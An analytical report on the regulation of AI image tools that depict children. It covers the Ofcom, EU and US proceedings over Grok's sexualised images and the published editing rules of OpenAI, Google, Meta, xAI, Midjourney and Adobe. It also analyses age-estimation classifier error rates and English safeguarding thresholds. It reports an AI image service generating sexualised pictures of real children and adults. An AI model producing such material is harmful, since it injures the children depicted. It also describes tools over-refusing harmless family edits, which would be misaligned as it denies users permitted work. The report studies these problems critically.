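The investigation covers X but not xAI because of how Parliament wrote the *Online Safety Act 2023*. Ofcom (2026) said in February that the Act broadly regulates services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot falls outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search several websites or databases for its answers, and it can't generate pornography.

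Even when the Act applies to a chatbot, it doesn't cover everything the chatbot makes. An image the chatbot creates for one user, without searching the internet, is generally outside the Act unless users can share it with others on the service or it is pornographic. If it is pornographic, the provider has to check the viewer's age.

The same picture could therefore have very different consequences for the company. If Grok posted a sexualised image of a schoolgirl on X, the network had duties to reduce the risk of this happening and to take the image down swiftly. If the separate app made an identical image for one man to keep on his phone, Ofcom could not investigate its creation, only whether the provider was checking users' ages, which would not protect the girl in the picture. The man might well be committing a crime, since possessing an intimate or sexual image of a child is illegal in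 the UK even if it is artificial, but his offence doesn't give the company a duty under the Act.

On 3 February the Information Commissioner's Office began investigating X and xAI under data protection law. It is examining how the companies developed and deployed Grok, whether they used personal data lawfully, and whether they had adequate safeguards against harmful altered images. A recognisable photograph of a child is personal data even if nobody shares the edited version, so this investigation could cover images that Ofcom's cannot.

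In October, Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content. It had found that, under specific conditions, accounts without a confirmed adult age could open pornography on X that should have been behind an age check. This was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X changed its system once Ofcom raised the matter. Ofcom then stopped assessing X's duties to protect child users from harmful content, without making a finding on them.

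The duties Ofcom set aside concern what children see when they use X. Images that other people make of children come under the rules on illegal content, including CSAM, and those rules remain part of the case. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), as updated on 14 October, lists the case as open. Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional finding, which X could answer before any final decision, and it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

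### Proceedings in Europe and the United States

The European Commission opened an investigation of X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. The investigation had no outcome by 3 December.

Vergnolle, who has studied X's obligations under this law, found that the company did not mention Grok as a possible risk in any of its three annual risk reports. She argues that it should have, because Grok is either part of X's service or closely connected to it. In one report, the company classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". When X wrote about protecting minors, it focused mainly on age checks and children's access to the platform.

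She also doubts that new legislation, such as the EU's December 2026 ban on nudification tools, will achieve much if the Commission doesn't enforce the rules it already has. Her argument is persuasive for X, since a proper risk assessment would have had to consider what people might do with a public photo editor. It is weaker for tools unconnected to a very large platform, because the duties she describes apply only to such platforms.

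Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, has a separate case against X about a different problem. The regulator's *Investigation commenced into X under Online Safety Code* (2026) announced in September that it would examine whether X keeps adult videos away from children and gives parents effective controls.

Most of the known US proceedings are lawsuits. *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) reports that California's attorney general announced an investigation of Grok in January but had given no public update by late November. The Tennessee teenagers' class action now also names Stability AI, another developer of image models. According to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, the plaintiff in a separate proposed class action alleges that xAI reused abusive pictures from Grok as training material. No court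 has yet tested that claim.

Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation and a court order against further violations. Its case depends partly on what the companies told the public about their safeguards. A company that had promised less might be harder to sue on that ground, even if its product harmed children just as much.

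xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, puts the responsibility on the people who ask for the pictures. In July it sued a man in South Carolina, alleging that he had used Grok to generate CSAM. This was the company's first lawsuit against a user, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. After Virginia and Oregon filed their cases, the company called the creation of such material "abhorrent" and said that offenders should face prosecution "to the fullest extent of the law".

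The company's systems received each instruction before they produced the picture, and could have blocked the request. Users who deliberately make abuse images deserve prosecution, but that doesn't settle whether the company should have let them make the images.

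## What do image services say they will do with pictures of children?

OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Midjourney and Adobe all forbid sexual pictures of children. They have published much less about ordinary pictures, such as a school photograph that somebody wants to turn into a birthday card, so a parent who reads a company's rules may not learn whether its service will edit a photograph of her child. OpenAI published clear rules for ordinary pictures in March 2025, but its later documents are vaguer.

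### OpenAI's ban on edits and what came after

In March 2025, OpenAI banned the editing of photographs of realistic-looking children. To enforce the ban, it built a classifier that sorted uploads by whether they showed a realistic child, a realistic adult or no realistic person. OpenAI designed it to treat a photograph of an adult and a child together as a photograph of a child, so a mother couldn't edit a snapshot of herself with her son. As written, the ban also covered turning the snapshot into a cartoon, because it applied to the uploaded photograph regardless of the style of the result.

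OpenAI let users generate pictures of adult public figures unless those people contacted the company to opt out. It blocked realistic pictures of famous minors whether or not anyone asked it to.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced the result of its planned review of the ban. In *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, last updated on 22 July 2025, it told users not to edit pictures of any real individual without that person's "explicit consent". It gave no separate rule for children and did not explain who could consent for a six-year-old. This general consent rule is the nearest thing to a successor to the ban, but it didn't necessarily replace it, since a company can require users to have consent and still refuse some edits itself.

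OpenAI disclosed more about a similar change to its video model, Sora 2. When Sora 2 launched on 30 September 2025, OpenAI restricted uploads and blocked videos of real people who had not agreed to appear through a feature then called cameo. If a classifier detected a possible minor in an upload, the service applied tighter limits to anything the user made from it.

By 23 March 2026, OpenAI's Sora let users turn photographs of family and friends into videos if they attested that the people shown had consented. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) mentions stricter limits for pictures of "kids and young-looking persons", which implies that Sora accepted some. The company didn't describe the limits. It closed the Sora app on 26 April and scheduled developers' access to end on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

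OpenAI's two latest system cards for still images contain no rule that allows or forbids edits of children's photographs, and no other public OpenAI document seems to contain one. The ban therefore has no known end date and may still be in force. *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published on 21 April, describes checks on uploads and extra evaluations for "higher-risk categories around minors". The September card for version 2.5 repeats this and adds combined analysis of the picture and the instruction.

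OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that it had made its policies for Sora stricter than those for image generation, because video is more realistic and adds motion and sound. If Sora accepted some photographs of children, the image service probably did too by then. The combined analysis in version 2.5 fits this explanation, since a company that refuses every edit of a child's photograph has less need to examine each instruction. But the combined analysis is weak evidence, because OpenAI would want the same check for photographs of adults.

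### Editing rules at the other companies

Adobe has enforced a ban that its written guidelines don't mention. In *What user guidelines have I violated* (FlexAce, 2025), an October 2025 post on Adobe's forum, a customer asked why an AI tool had rejected an edit. A community manager replied that nobody could currently use the tool to edit pictures of children "under any circumstances", even though this request was "completely innocent". The customer didn't remember seeing such a rule in the user guidelines.

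At the end of that year another customer complained in *Your AI logic for user guidelines is highly flawed* (sswitze1, 2025) that Adobe's Firefly wouldn't smooth wrinkled shirts in family portraits, although Google's Nano Banana would. Someone replied on the forum that Firefly would not generate an image if there were children in the photo.

Adobe's guidelines, updated on 15 May 2026, forbid users to depict minors nude or in a sexual manner, but don't cover whether a parent can have a child's shirt smoothed in a photo. Adobe may have lifted its ban by that date, but a customer couldn't tell from the guidelines.

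Google's clearest restriction depends on the age of the user. Its *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps* tells adults how to upload and edit pictures and says that editing isn't available to under-18s. Google applied a similar rule in December 2025, when it opened image generation to younger users of Workspace, its software for schools and businesses (Google, 2025). They can ask Gemini to change a picture it has generated, but they can't use uploaded pictures.

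This should make it harder for pupils to misuse photographs of their classmates, at least if Google knows the pupils' ages. It doesn't limit adults who upload a child's photograph, and the guide to the Gemini app doesn't seem to have a rule for that case.

xAI and Midjourney restrict harmful edits of real people without saying much about harmless ones. xAI publishes its current policy, in force since 14 August 2026, under its new name. In it, SpaceXSI (2026) forbids users to undress real people, to alter their likeness so as to show them "in an intimate or sexual context", or to sexualise or exploit children. The policy doesn't mention "revealing clothing", the subject of the January restriction on Grok's X account. According to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), the company described the January change as a technological measure. A user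 who reads only the policy therefore can't tell whether Grok would put a child in a swimming costume.

Midjourney's undated *Community Guidelines* forbid users to edit pictures of real people in ways that could lead to harassment, abuse or harm. A birthday card would presumably be allowed. Midjourney also warns that a request that gets through its automatic filters isn't necessarily allowed.

### Invented children and Google's setting for developers

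Google lets developers who use its image models in their own software choose whether the models may show children. For Imagen, an older family of image models, Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* lists three options: people of all ages, adults only, or no people. If a developer chose nothing, Imagen 4 allowed all ages, while most other versions allowed adults only.

Those defaults no longer apply. Google set 17 August 2026 as the closing date for every Imagen model and told developers to move to its Gemini Nano Banana models, according to Firebase's Hindi migration guide, *Imagen से Gemini Nano Banana मॉडल पर माइग्रेट करना*. A newer API has a similar setting, which Google Cloud documented in April 2026 with the same three options but no fixed default. If the developer doesn't choose, "The model will decide whether to generate images of people." Google doesn't explain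 how the model decides.

It is also unclear which developers may use the "all ages" setting. In July 2026 Pereira, a developer for a Brazilian company, posted *Request allowlist access for personGeneration* on Google's forum, asking for special permission to use the setting with Gemini 3 Pro Image. The company wanted to illustrate personalised picture books, each based on a photograph supplied by a parent. The reply referred him to a sales representative or another forum.

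That same month, a developer in France tried a similar idea on the same model without special permission. In *Content policy clarification*, the developer reported turning photographs of their own children into superhero illustrations 24 times without a refusal, and asked Google to confirm the rule. The test couldn't establish the rule, because a service that blocked one in ten such requests at random would still let 24 in a row through about 8% of the time.

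By contrast, a customer who wanted to turn a picture into a video was refused. In *Blocked from Paid Video Feature (Veo/Imagen) due to Allowlist Error 17301594*, the customer linked the refusal to a "Child" safety category and concluded that Google would have to add the project to an allowlist, a list of approved customers.

The only regional limit in these exchanges also concerns video. In *Request allowlist access for Veo 3.1 person generation* (2026), a developer in Sweden cited Google's documentation for its video model Veo as allowing only the "adults only" setting in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa, but the service had rejected even that setting for the developer. Google's guides to the image setting don't give a regional limit on children.

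Adobe also seems to have been stricter about video than about still images. In January 2026 a customer with a commercial account couldn't generate a baby in a car safety seat. A forum expert replied, in *Gallery depicts babies and children* (2026), that Adobe did or should allow invented children in still images, but prohibited them in video. Another customer, KeenEyeD, reported in *User guidelines AI needs a big tweak* (2026) being unable to turn storybook pictures of children into a video, even though Firefly had made the pictures.

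### Other differences between apps and developer access

OpenAI's usage policies apply to developers as well as people who use ChatGPT directly. OpenAI bans developers who fail to deal with persistent abuse on their apps. It also recommends that they add their own safeguards, including classifiers that look for CSAM that has not yet been catalogued.

The same policy can produce different results in different products. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that the API refused pictures that ChatGPT would make, even on a "low" moderation setting. The complaint wasn't specifically about children. Some business customers could also face fewer checks than other users. According to Sora 2's system card, OpenAI scanned business customers' material for CSAM unless they met "strict criteria for removal". OpenAI didn't publish those criteria.

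xAI has one acceptable use policy for consumers, developers and businesses. In a separate framework for severe risks, xAI (2026) reserves the right to give consumers and "sophisticated businesses" different features. Midjourney mostly avoids the issue by not offering an API, with a few rare exceptions.

### Named and famous children

In July 2026 Meta briefly let people using its new image generator, Muse Image, put somebody else into an AI picture by typing an Instagram username. The feature worked by default with adults' public accounts, and anyone who didn't want strangers to use their photographs had to opt out in their settings. According to The Decoder's *Muse Image is technically impressive but Meta's use of Instagram photos raises*, opting out didn't delete pictures that people had already made.

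Meta excluded private accounts and accounts belonging to under-18s. But Ticong (2026) points out in *Meta’s Muse Image Faces Backlash Over Instagram Consent* that the company didn't explain how it would handle pictures of children in adults' public posts. This matters most for young children, whose pictures are usually on a parent's account and so may have had no protection by default.

The talent agency CAA demanded that Meta make protection "the default on Muse Image, not the exception". Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI laboratory, told Axios that the company was "being thoughtful" about what to do next (*Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*, 2026). Meta removed the feature on 10 July, three days after launch, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026).

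Meta's other published rules mostly concern removing pictures after someone has posted them. A parent can ask Meta to remove a picture of a child under 13 from the Meta AI app. Meta normally requires those aged 13 to 17 to ask for themselves, which could be hard for a teenager too ashamed to tell anyone. In *Additional protection of minors*, Meta also promises to remove attacks on "unintentionally famous minors" if a legal guardian asks. That could help a child who has become famous through a viral video, but only after the attack has appeared.

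The other companies say little specifically about named children. Google explicitly includes celebrities in its "adults only" setting, but doesn't say in its explanation of "all ages" whether that setting includes famous children. Midjourney forbids offensive pictures of celebrities, and xAI forbids deceptive impersonation of any real person. Neither rule makes clear whether a fan may generate a harmless picture of a 15-year-old singer.

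### Humiliating, violent and misleading pictures

Most of the rules that could cover faked fights and other humiliating pictures apply equally to adults and children. xAI forbids users to defame people or portray them "in a false light". Adobe bans privacy violations and misleading content that could cause real-world harm. Midjourney bans deception, gore and pictures of people in showers or on toilets. A pupil who made a picture to humiliate a classmate would probably break at least one of these rules.

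OpenAI bans harassment and bullying and lists several harms specific to minors. Some of these, such as dangerous challenges and unhealthy dieting, mainly concern children who use a service or see its output. The ban on shaming a minor's body or appearance could also protect a child in someone else's photograph. In its September 2026 card, OpenAI adds that its service should guard against "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people", whatever their age.

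In 2025 OpenAI generally allowed violence in artistic or fictional pictures and tried to block realistic, graphic violence only "in certain contexts". A picture of a girl tied to a chair might be a still for a school play or part of a ransom demand, and OpenAI doesn't explain in its published rule how the service tells them apart.

### The rules side by side

The table covers non-sexual pictures. "Not stated" means the company's published image rules and guides described above don't answer the question. The company may still allow or block such pictures in practice.

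| Company and date | Invent a realistic child | Edit a child's photograph | Depict a named or famous child | Barred besides sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Allowed | Barred | Barred for famous minors, if realistic; not stated for others | Some realistic graphic violence |
| OpenAI, July 2025 to September 2026 | Not stated | Barred without the person's consent; no rule stated for children | Not stated | Harassment, bullying, fraud, shaming a minor's appearance |
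| Google, December 2025 to April 2026 | Allowed under one developer setting; not stated for the Gemini app | Barred for users under 18; not stated for adult users | Not stated | Not stated in its guides to image tools |
| Meta, July 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Barred for under-18s' Instagram accounts, in a feature since withdrawn; otherwise not stated | Attacks on "unintentionally famous" minors, if a guardian asks for removal |
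| xAI, August 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Defamation, false light, deceptive impersonation |
| Midjourney, undated | Not stated | Barred if it could lead to harm; otherwise not stated | Barred if offensive or harmful; otherwise not stated | Gore, violence, harassment, deception |
| Adobe, May 2026 | Not stated; a forum expert said allowed in January 2026 | Not stated; staff said barred in October 2025 | Not stated | Graphic violence, harmful deception, privacy violations |

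### What the public rules leave out, and why

The six companies' current written rules don't cover many ordinary requests. For example, a 40-year-old woman might want to restore her own school photograph from 1994. She consents as an adult, but the picture shows a child. OpenAI's 2025 ban would have stopped her, and none of the current rules addresses her case. A tourist whose holiday picture has somebody else's children in the background would have the same difficulty.

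The rules on intimate pictures can also fit children poorly. In *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026), xAI promises to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request, which people can make without an account. But it defines the material by the lack of the person's consent and has no separate rule for children, whose agreement would not make a sexual picture acceptable.

Vague rules also make a service harder for outsiders to judge, because they can't measure over-refusal without knowing what the policy allows. When Firefly refused to smooth a shirt, the customer thought it was a mistake, but the forum reply suggested that the tool was working as Adobe intended.

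None of the companies has fully explained why it leaves these details out, but one likely reason is that they want room to change the rules as people find new ways to misuse their tools. Midjourney tells users that its list of bans "is not an exhaustive list" and that it may act against anyone who violates the spirit of the guidelines. This helps a small team respond to misuse it didn't foresee, but it leaves a cautious parent unsure what she may do.

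Some services may have no short rule to publish. For example, the decision of OpenAI's monitoring model about a beach scene may depend on the child's pose and the exact instruction. OpenAI could still publish examples of edits it would normally accept or refuse.

Lawyers may also advise companies to promise less. People could hold a company to a published rule about children's photographs, much as Virginia is using xAI's public statements against it.

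The best argument for secrecy is that details can help offenders. If a company published the exact point at which its classifier treats a face as a child's, someone could use it to avoid detection. The argument is much weaker for a plain rule against editing children's photographs, since anyone who tries will soon discover the rule. The thresholds in English safeguarding law are public, so abusers can read them, but they can't fully control what a teacher notices. Image companies have more reason than councils to keep the finer details of detection private, because the user of an image service chooses both the picture and the words.

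## How can a system tell that a picture shows a real child?

Even a clear rule about children's photographs only works if the service can recognise the pictures it applies to. The service has to judge separately whether the person shown is under 18 and whether that person is real and identifiable. A system can get one right and the other wrong. For example, it might recognise that a realistic picture of an invented six-year-old shows a child but wrongly classify the child as real, or recognise that a photograph of a 17-year-old in a suit shows a real person but estimate their age as 23.

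### What evidence does the system have?

| Evidence | Is this person under 18? | Is this a real, identifiable person? |
|---|---|---|
| The face | Good evidence for small children, poor evidence in the late teens | People who know the child may recognise the face, even if the service can't |
| The setting | A primary classroom or a birthday cake with a number on it suggests an age | A school badge or team shirt narrows down who the child is |
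| Words in the request | The user may mention an age or a school year | "My daughter" suggests a real child, and "a character in my story" an invented one |
| A name | Useful mainly for famous children, whose ages are public | Strong evidence if the child is famous or the user also names a school |
| Earlier turns of the conversation | The user may have given the age several messages ago | The service may know that it invented the person earlier, or that the picture began as an upload |

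A system should give more weight to what the user writes when it suggests that the person pictured is a child than when it suggests an adult. Someone who wants a forbidden edit has an obvious motive to call a child an adult, while hardly anyone gains by calling an adult a child.

The system should consider earlier messages as well as the latest one. If a user mentions in the first message that a girl is in Year 9 and uploads her picture four messages later, a check on the last message alone would miss the best evidence of her age. The service should also remember what it concluded about the original upload, because an edit can make a child look older. This has good uses, such as picturing how a missing child might look now, but the edited picture still shows a real child.

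A realistic picture may not show a real person. As described, OpenAI's 2025 classifier would flag a convincing AI picture of an invented boy, but it could pass a recognisable painted portrait of a real boy as containing no photorealistic person. A label showing that AI produced the file doesn't prove that the child is invented, because an edited photograph of a real child could carry the same label.

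Face recognition is a poor way to tell whether a picture shows a real child. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), a continuing series of tests by the US standards institute NIST, explains that age estimation needs only one picture, which the operator can then delete. Face recognition compares two pictures to decide whether they show the same person, so an image company would need a collection of children's faces, which would itself be a serious privacy risk. Even then, failing to find a match wouldn't show that the child was invented.

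The service doesn't need to know who the child is, because someone could recognise her from nearly any clear photograph of her face. It can therefore presume that a realistic upload shows a real person. The clearest exception is a picture the service itself made from text alone, without using anyone's name.

### OpenAI's classifier in numbers

OpenAI tested its 2025 classifier on close to 4,000 pictures of children and adults, some photorealistic and some not. Of these, 1,113 showed photorealistic children. The classifier had a recall of 0.97 for this group, so it found about 1,080 of them and missed about 33. Its precision was 0.80, so one in five of its "child" labels was wrong, or about 270 pictures.

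Many of these false alarms were a deliberate trade-off, since OpenAI had tuned the classifier to label doubtful cases as "child". The effect shows in the recall for photorealistic adults, which was only 0.776. The classifier failed to label about 206 of the 919 adults correctly. It very rarely missed a person altogether (recall for people of any age was 0.99), so nearly all of the 206 must have been labelled "child". This implies that it mistook about one adult in five for a child, and that adults made up most of the 270 false alarms.

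OpenAI didn't publish the ages of the 33 children its classifier missed. If most were 17, the classifier worked better for the youngest children than the total suggests. The misses would be much more worrying if some of the children were five.

These figures are also more than a year and a half old. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had kept improving its safety classifiers since then, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for a newer image model, ChatGPT Images 2.6. The 2025 results still show how such a classifier behaves, but they shouldn't be read as a measure of OpenAI's current system.

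### Why most flags could be wrong

More than a quarter of the pictures in OpenAI's test showed photorealistic children. The share among real uploads is probably different, and the classifier's precision depends heavily on that share. The classifier wrongly flagged about 270 of the roughly 2,890 pictures that did not show photorealistic children, or 9.3%. If that rate stays the same, a service where a smaller share of uploads show children will make fewer correct flags and slightly more wrong ones over the same number of uploads.

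The table below is an illustration, not a measurement. It applies the test's error rates to 100,000 uploads.

| Share of uploads showing children | Children caught | Children missed | Other pictures wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 970 | 30 | about 9,300 | 9% |
| 5% | 4,850 | 150 | about 8,900 | 35% |
| 20% | 19,400 | 600 | about 7,500 | 72% |

At 5%, nearly two in three flags would be wrong, even with the classifier as good at finding children as it was in the test.

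The number of false alarms also depends on what the other uploads show. If they were all photographs of adults, the classifier would wrongly flag about one in five, or some 19,000 pictures, and precision would drop to about 20%. But OpenAI's test categories all involved people, and users also upload pictures of kitchens, dogs and receipts. A classifier should rarely mistake these for children, so the real number of false alarms could be well below 8,900.

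Even small error rates produce many mistakes on a popular service. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), people create more than 3 billion images a week with its tools. The company doesn't say how many start from an upload. If one in a hundred did, and 5% of those uploads showed children, the 2025 error rates would mean about 45,000 missed photographs of children and 2.7 million false alarms every week.

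This kind of flag is therefore a reason to apply the rules for children to a picture or to check it again, but it would be a very poor reason to ban somebody.

### How well can software judge a teenager's age?

Age estimation works best on very young children. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) reports an average error of only nine months for children up to five, whose faces change quickly. The model it tested also tended to overestimate the ages of younger people and underestimate those of older ones. Overestimation is a problem for child protection because teenagers could be mistaken for adults.

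A child's age is hardest to judge in the late teens, which is also where the legal line falls. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026), which reviews earlier research before presenting its own system, says that accuracy "collapses" among adolescents and that models trained mostly on adults do poorly on children. It recommends checking how often software mistakes a child for an adult, because an average error in years can hide these mistakes.

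Hanaoka and colleagues measured how often software estimated that a 17-year-old was 25 or older, an error of at least seven years. In their August 2025 results, the rate ranged from 1.9% for the best of 33 algorithms to 52% for the worst, with a median of about 8%. The best algorithm estimated that only 0.1% of 14-year-olds were 25 or older.

An algorithm that classified people as adults at an estimated age of 18 would misclassify many more teenagers than one with a higher threshold. Even the best algorithms needed a threshold of 22 to keep the share of 17-year-olds misclassified as adults below 10%, and a threshold of 26 to keep it below 1%.

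Those results came from well-lit, front-facing photographs taken in immigration offices. Most of the algorithms were less accurate on webcam pictures from border crossings. In the office photographs, one algorithm estimated that 2.6% of boys aged 14 to 17 were 25 or older. In the border pictures, it made that mistake for 25% of boys in that age group. The best algorithms lost much less accuracy. Family snapshots vary even more, with faces turned away, half in shadow or behind sunglasses. Software that analyses the body as well as the face can do better when the face is small or hidden, according to *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour*.

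Age estimates also vary between photographs of the same person. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the algorithms on self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina took every day in much the same pose. The estimates of his age changed by an average of one to three years from one day to the next, depending on the algorithm. A service could easily classify two photographs of the same 16-year-old differently, which is another reason for it to keep a record of what it has already determined about a person in the conversation.

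Age-estimation errors vary between groups. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025), a set of slides on the same tests, gives an average error of 1.8 years for East European men and 3.3 years for East African women, among people aged 14 to 30. The differences can be even larger for mistakes near age 18. One of the most accurate algorithms in the August 2025 results estimated that 7% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa were at least 25, compared with 2% of girls born in Eastern Europe and 0.3% of boys born in East Africa. Most of the algorithms made this error more often with girls. Nearly all the AI-generated abuse images that the IWF assesses show girls, so the software tends to work least well for the children who most need it.

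These differences are by sex and region of birth, so they can't show the effect of skin tone on its own. Hanaoka and colleagues decided not to estimate skin tone from the photographs, because lighting and camera settings distort it and because it is only one of many facial features that could affect the result. Those are sound technical reasons, but without such estimates an image company can't tell a parent whether its service protects dark-skinned children equally well. The company would have to test this itself, using pictures whose subjects had described their own skin tone.

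Age estimation is improving. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) rates its assurance as low to medium, partly because NIST's 2024 tests found average errors of around three to five years for teenagers. By August 2025, the best algorithms had reduced this error to less than two years on good photographs. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that the newest algorithms had smaller gaps between demographic groups. The lowest rate it reported for mistaking under-age people for 25 or older was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point, close to the best result from the previous summer.

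### What do people do when they can't be sure of someone's age?

In English law, section 51 of the *Modern Slavery Act 2015* applies when a public authority isn't certain of someone's age but has reasonable grounds to believe that the person may be a victim of trafficking and may be under 18. The authority must then assume that the person is a child when it provides support, until a council assesses the person's age or somebody establishes it in another way.

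Parliament required the authority only to have a reasonable belief that the person may be a child, even if it does not think the person probably is one. This is because a trafficked 16-year-old who is treated as an adult could lose the protection she needs while officials wait for proof.

When a council applies the presumption, an adult wrongly treated as a child could end up living among children. Wrongly treating an adult's photograph as a child's puts nobody in danger, so in this respect the case for the presumption is stronger for an image service.

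It is weaker in another respect, because section 51 applies only until someone has looked into the person's age, and an image service normally never does. If its classifier classifies a 22-year-old as 16, the service will keep treating her as 16 unless she has a way to correct the error.

The legal age for buying alcohol in Britain is 18, but many shops ask anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age. The seven-year margin allows for cashiers' mistakes in judging age. It works well because customers can prove their age with a driving licence, which takes perhaps half a minute for an adult who has one.

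Hanaoka and colleagues calculated how many adults would have to prove their age if software applied the same margin. With the threshold at 25, the algorithm that was best at spotting 17-year-olds would flag 14% of adults, assuming equal numbers of customers at every age from 18 to 71. Even perfect software would flag 13%, because people aged 18 to 24 make up that share of the group. Better software would therefore barely reduce the number of checks, since almost all of them result from the margin itself.

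Raising the age threshold to 28 would cut the share of 17-year-olds who get through from 1.9% to 0.7%, but it would increase the share of adults stopped to 19%.

If an image service copied the margin without the proof of age, it would ban many people in their early twenties who would otherwise face only a brief question. Proof is also harder to give online. A user can show her own driving licence, but it doesn't prove the age of the friend next to her in the picture.

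### Is this unfair to young-looking adults?

A 23-year-old woman may reasonably resent being unable to change the background of her own graduation photograph because a system estimates her age as 16. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* found that its model's estimates followed how old people looked more closely than how old they were, so the same adults are likely to be misjudged repeatedly. Some of them have medical conditions that make them look young, and may already be tired of being mistaken for children.

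Whether the restriction is justified depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the person is under 18, *H* the harm expected from treating a child as an adult, and *C* the cost of treating an adult as a child. Treating the person as a child does less expected harm overall when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the service should presume childhood only when *p* is above 50%. If treating a child as an adult is 99 times as bad as the opposite mistake, a 1% chance is enough. In the illustration where 5% of uploads showed children, a flagged picture had a 35% chance of showing a child. Acting on the flag would then be right as long as treating a child as an adult was at least about twice as bad as the opposite mistake.

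The value of *H* depends on the edit. Brightening a dark photograph does a child almost no harm, so it hardly matters whether the person is 17 or 19. Changing her clothes for a swimming costume could seriously harm her if she is a child, while an adult who is refused loses one picture, so a slight doubt about age should be enough to stop that edit. The objection therefore succeeds against a service that refuses *every* edit to anyone who looks young, but it is weak against one that applies the presumption only to edits that could seriously harm a child.

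A service doesn't need to estimate age to block the worst edits. If it refuses to undress any real person, a 17-year-old whom the classifier takes for 25 is still protected. OpenAI went further when it launched Sora 2, restricting uploads that showed any realistic person. That rule treats young-looking and older-looking adults alike, and it is easier to enforce, since OpenAI's 2025 classifier was better at detecting people than at sorting them by age. But it also takes harmless edits away from every adult, which is a serious drawback for a service that people use mainly to edit their own pictures.

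A service could also let adults correct the mistake. Hanaoka reports that one algorithm's average error fell from 3.0 to 2.0 years when it also received an earlier photograph of the same person, taken at a known age. A user who had proved her age once could keep such a photograph on her account. The company would have to store sensitive data about her face and check that each new upload showed her, so this should be optional. It also wouldn't help with pictures of her friends.

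### Group photographs

OpenAI's 2025 practice of labelling a group of adults and children as "child" is the safer choice, because one label determines how everyone in the picture is protected. But a couple's wedding photograph can then fall under the rules for children because of one child in the background.

False alarms also become more likely as the number of faces in a picture grows if the software judges each face separately. Suppose it mistakes one adult in 20 for a child, and its errors are independent. A portrait of one adult would trigger the rule 5% of the time, and a picture of ten adults about 40% of the time. NIST's results are of little help here because its testers removed border photographs in which they found more than one face.

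A more precise system would label each person and check whom the edit affects. Removing a stranger's child from the background of a holiday picture, if anything, protects that child's privacy. The system could allow this while still refusing to change the child's clothes or pose.

This only works if the model doesn't change the other people in the picture. The service would need to compare the edited picture with the original and withhold the edited one if a child's face or body had changed unexpectedly. Until it can do that reliably, the label for the whole picture is the better choice for any edit that could harm a child.

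### Childhood photographs of people who are now adults

When a 40-year-old woman uploads her school photograph from 1994, a classifier that labels it "child" is correct about the picture but can't determine how old she is today. Faded colours, a date printed in the corner or the user's explanation may suggest that the picture is old, but anyone can make a new photograph look faded, and the user may not be the girl in it.

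For sexual content, the person's age in the picture is the one that counts. The abuse victim "Olivia" is now an adult, but the pictures of her as a child are still images of child abuse. Evidence about a photograph's date should never relax this rule.

Repairing a crease in a school portrait that the user says dates from 1994 would be harmless even if the photograph were taken last week, so the service can accept the user's explanation without checking it. Other edits would be acceptable only if the girl in the portrait had since grown up. The service can't verify that, so it should treat her as a child, even though this will sometimes frustrate a woman who only wants to have fun with her own old photograph.

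## How much suspicion should be enough to refuse?

Even when a service knows a photograph shows a real child, it rarely knows why somebody wants to change it. It would be useless for family photographs if it refused whenever it could imagine a bad motive, but it would hardly ever refuse if it waited for proof. English child protection law avoids this choice by using several thresholds, each tied to a different response.

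### From a child in need to a care order

Section 17 of the *Children Act 1989* doesn't depend on suspicion. A child is "in need" if, without the council's help, she is unlikely to reach or keep a reasonable standard of health or development, or her health or development is likely to suffer significantly. Every disabled child also qualifies, however well the family is coping. The council responds by offering services, which can include accommodation or cash.

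Child Law Advice, a legal information service, places section 17 support on a continuum between early help and child protection enquiries. According to the law firm Stone King (2026), the 2026 guidance combines section 17 support with targeted early help in a single service called Family Help. Local safeguarding partners will publish the threshold for referring a family to Family Help.

A council begins section 47 enquiries when it has "reasonable cause to suspect" significant harm, whether the harm is already happening or is only likely. The Transparency Project, a charity that explains the family courts, defines "significant" as serious enough to justify state intervention in a family's life. Council staff must take reasonable steps to see the child unless they already know enough. If somebody refuses to let them, the *Children Act 1989* requires the council to apply for a court order,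 unless it is satisfied that it can keep the child safe without one.

The tests generally become harder to meet as the powers grow:

| Section of the Act | Grounds | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | The child needs services to stay healthy or develop normally, or is disabled | The council offers help to the child and family |
| 47 | The council has reasonable cause to suspect significant harm | The council must make enquiries |
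| 43 | The applicant has reasonable cause to suspect significant harm | A court may order an assessment of the child |
| 46 | A police officer has reasonable cause to believe that the child is otherwise likely to suffer significant harm | The police may move the child, or prevent her removal from a safe place |
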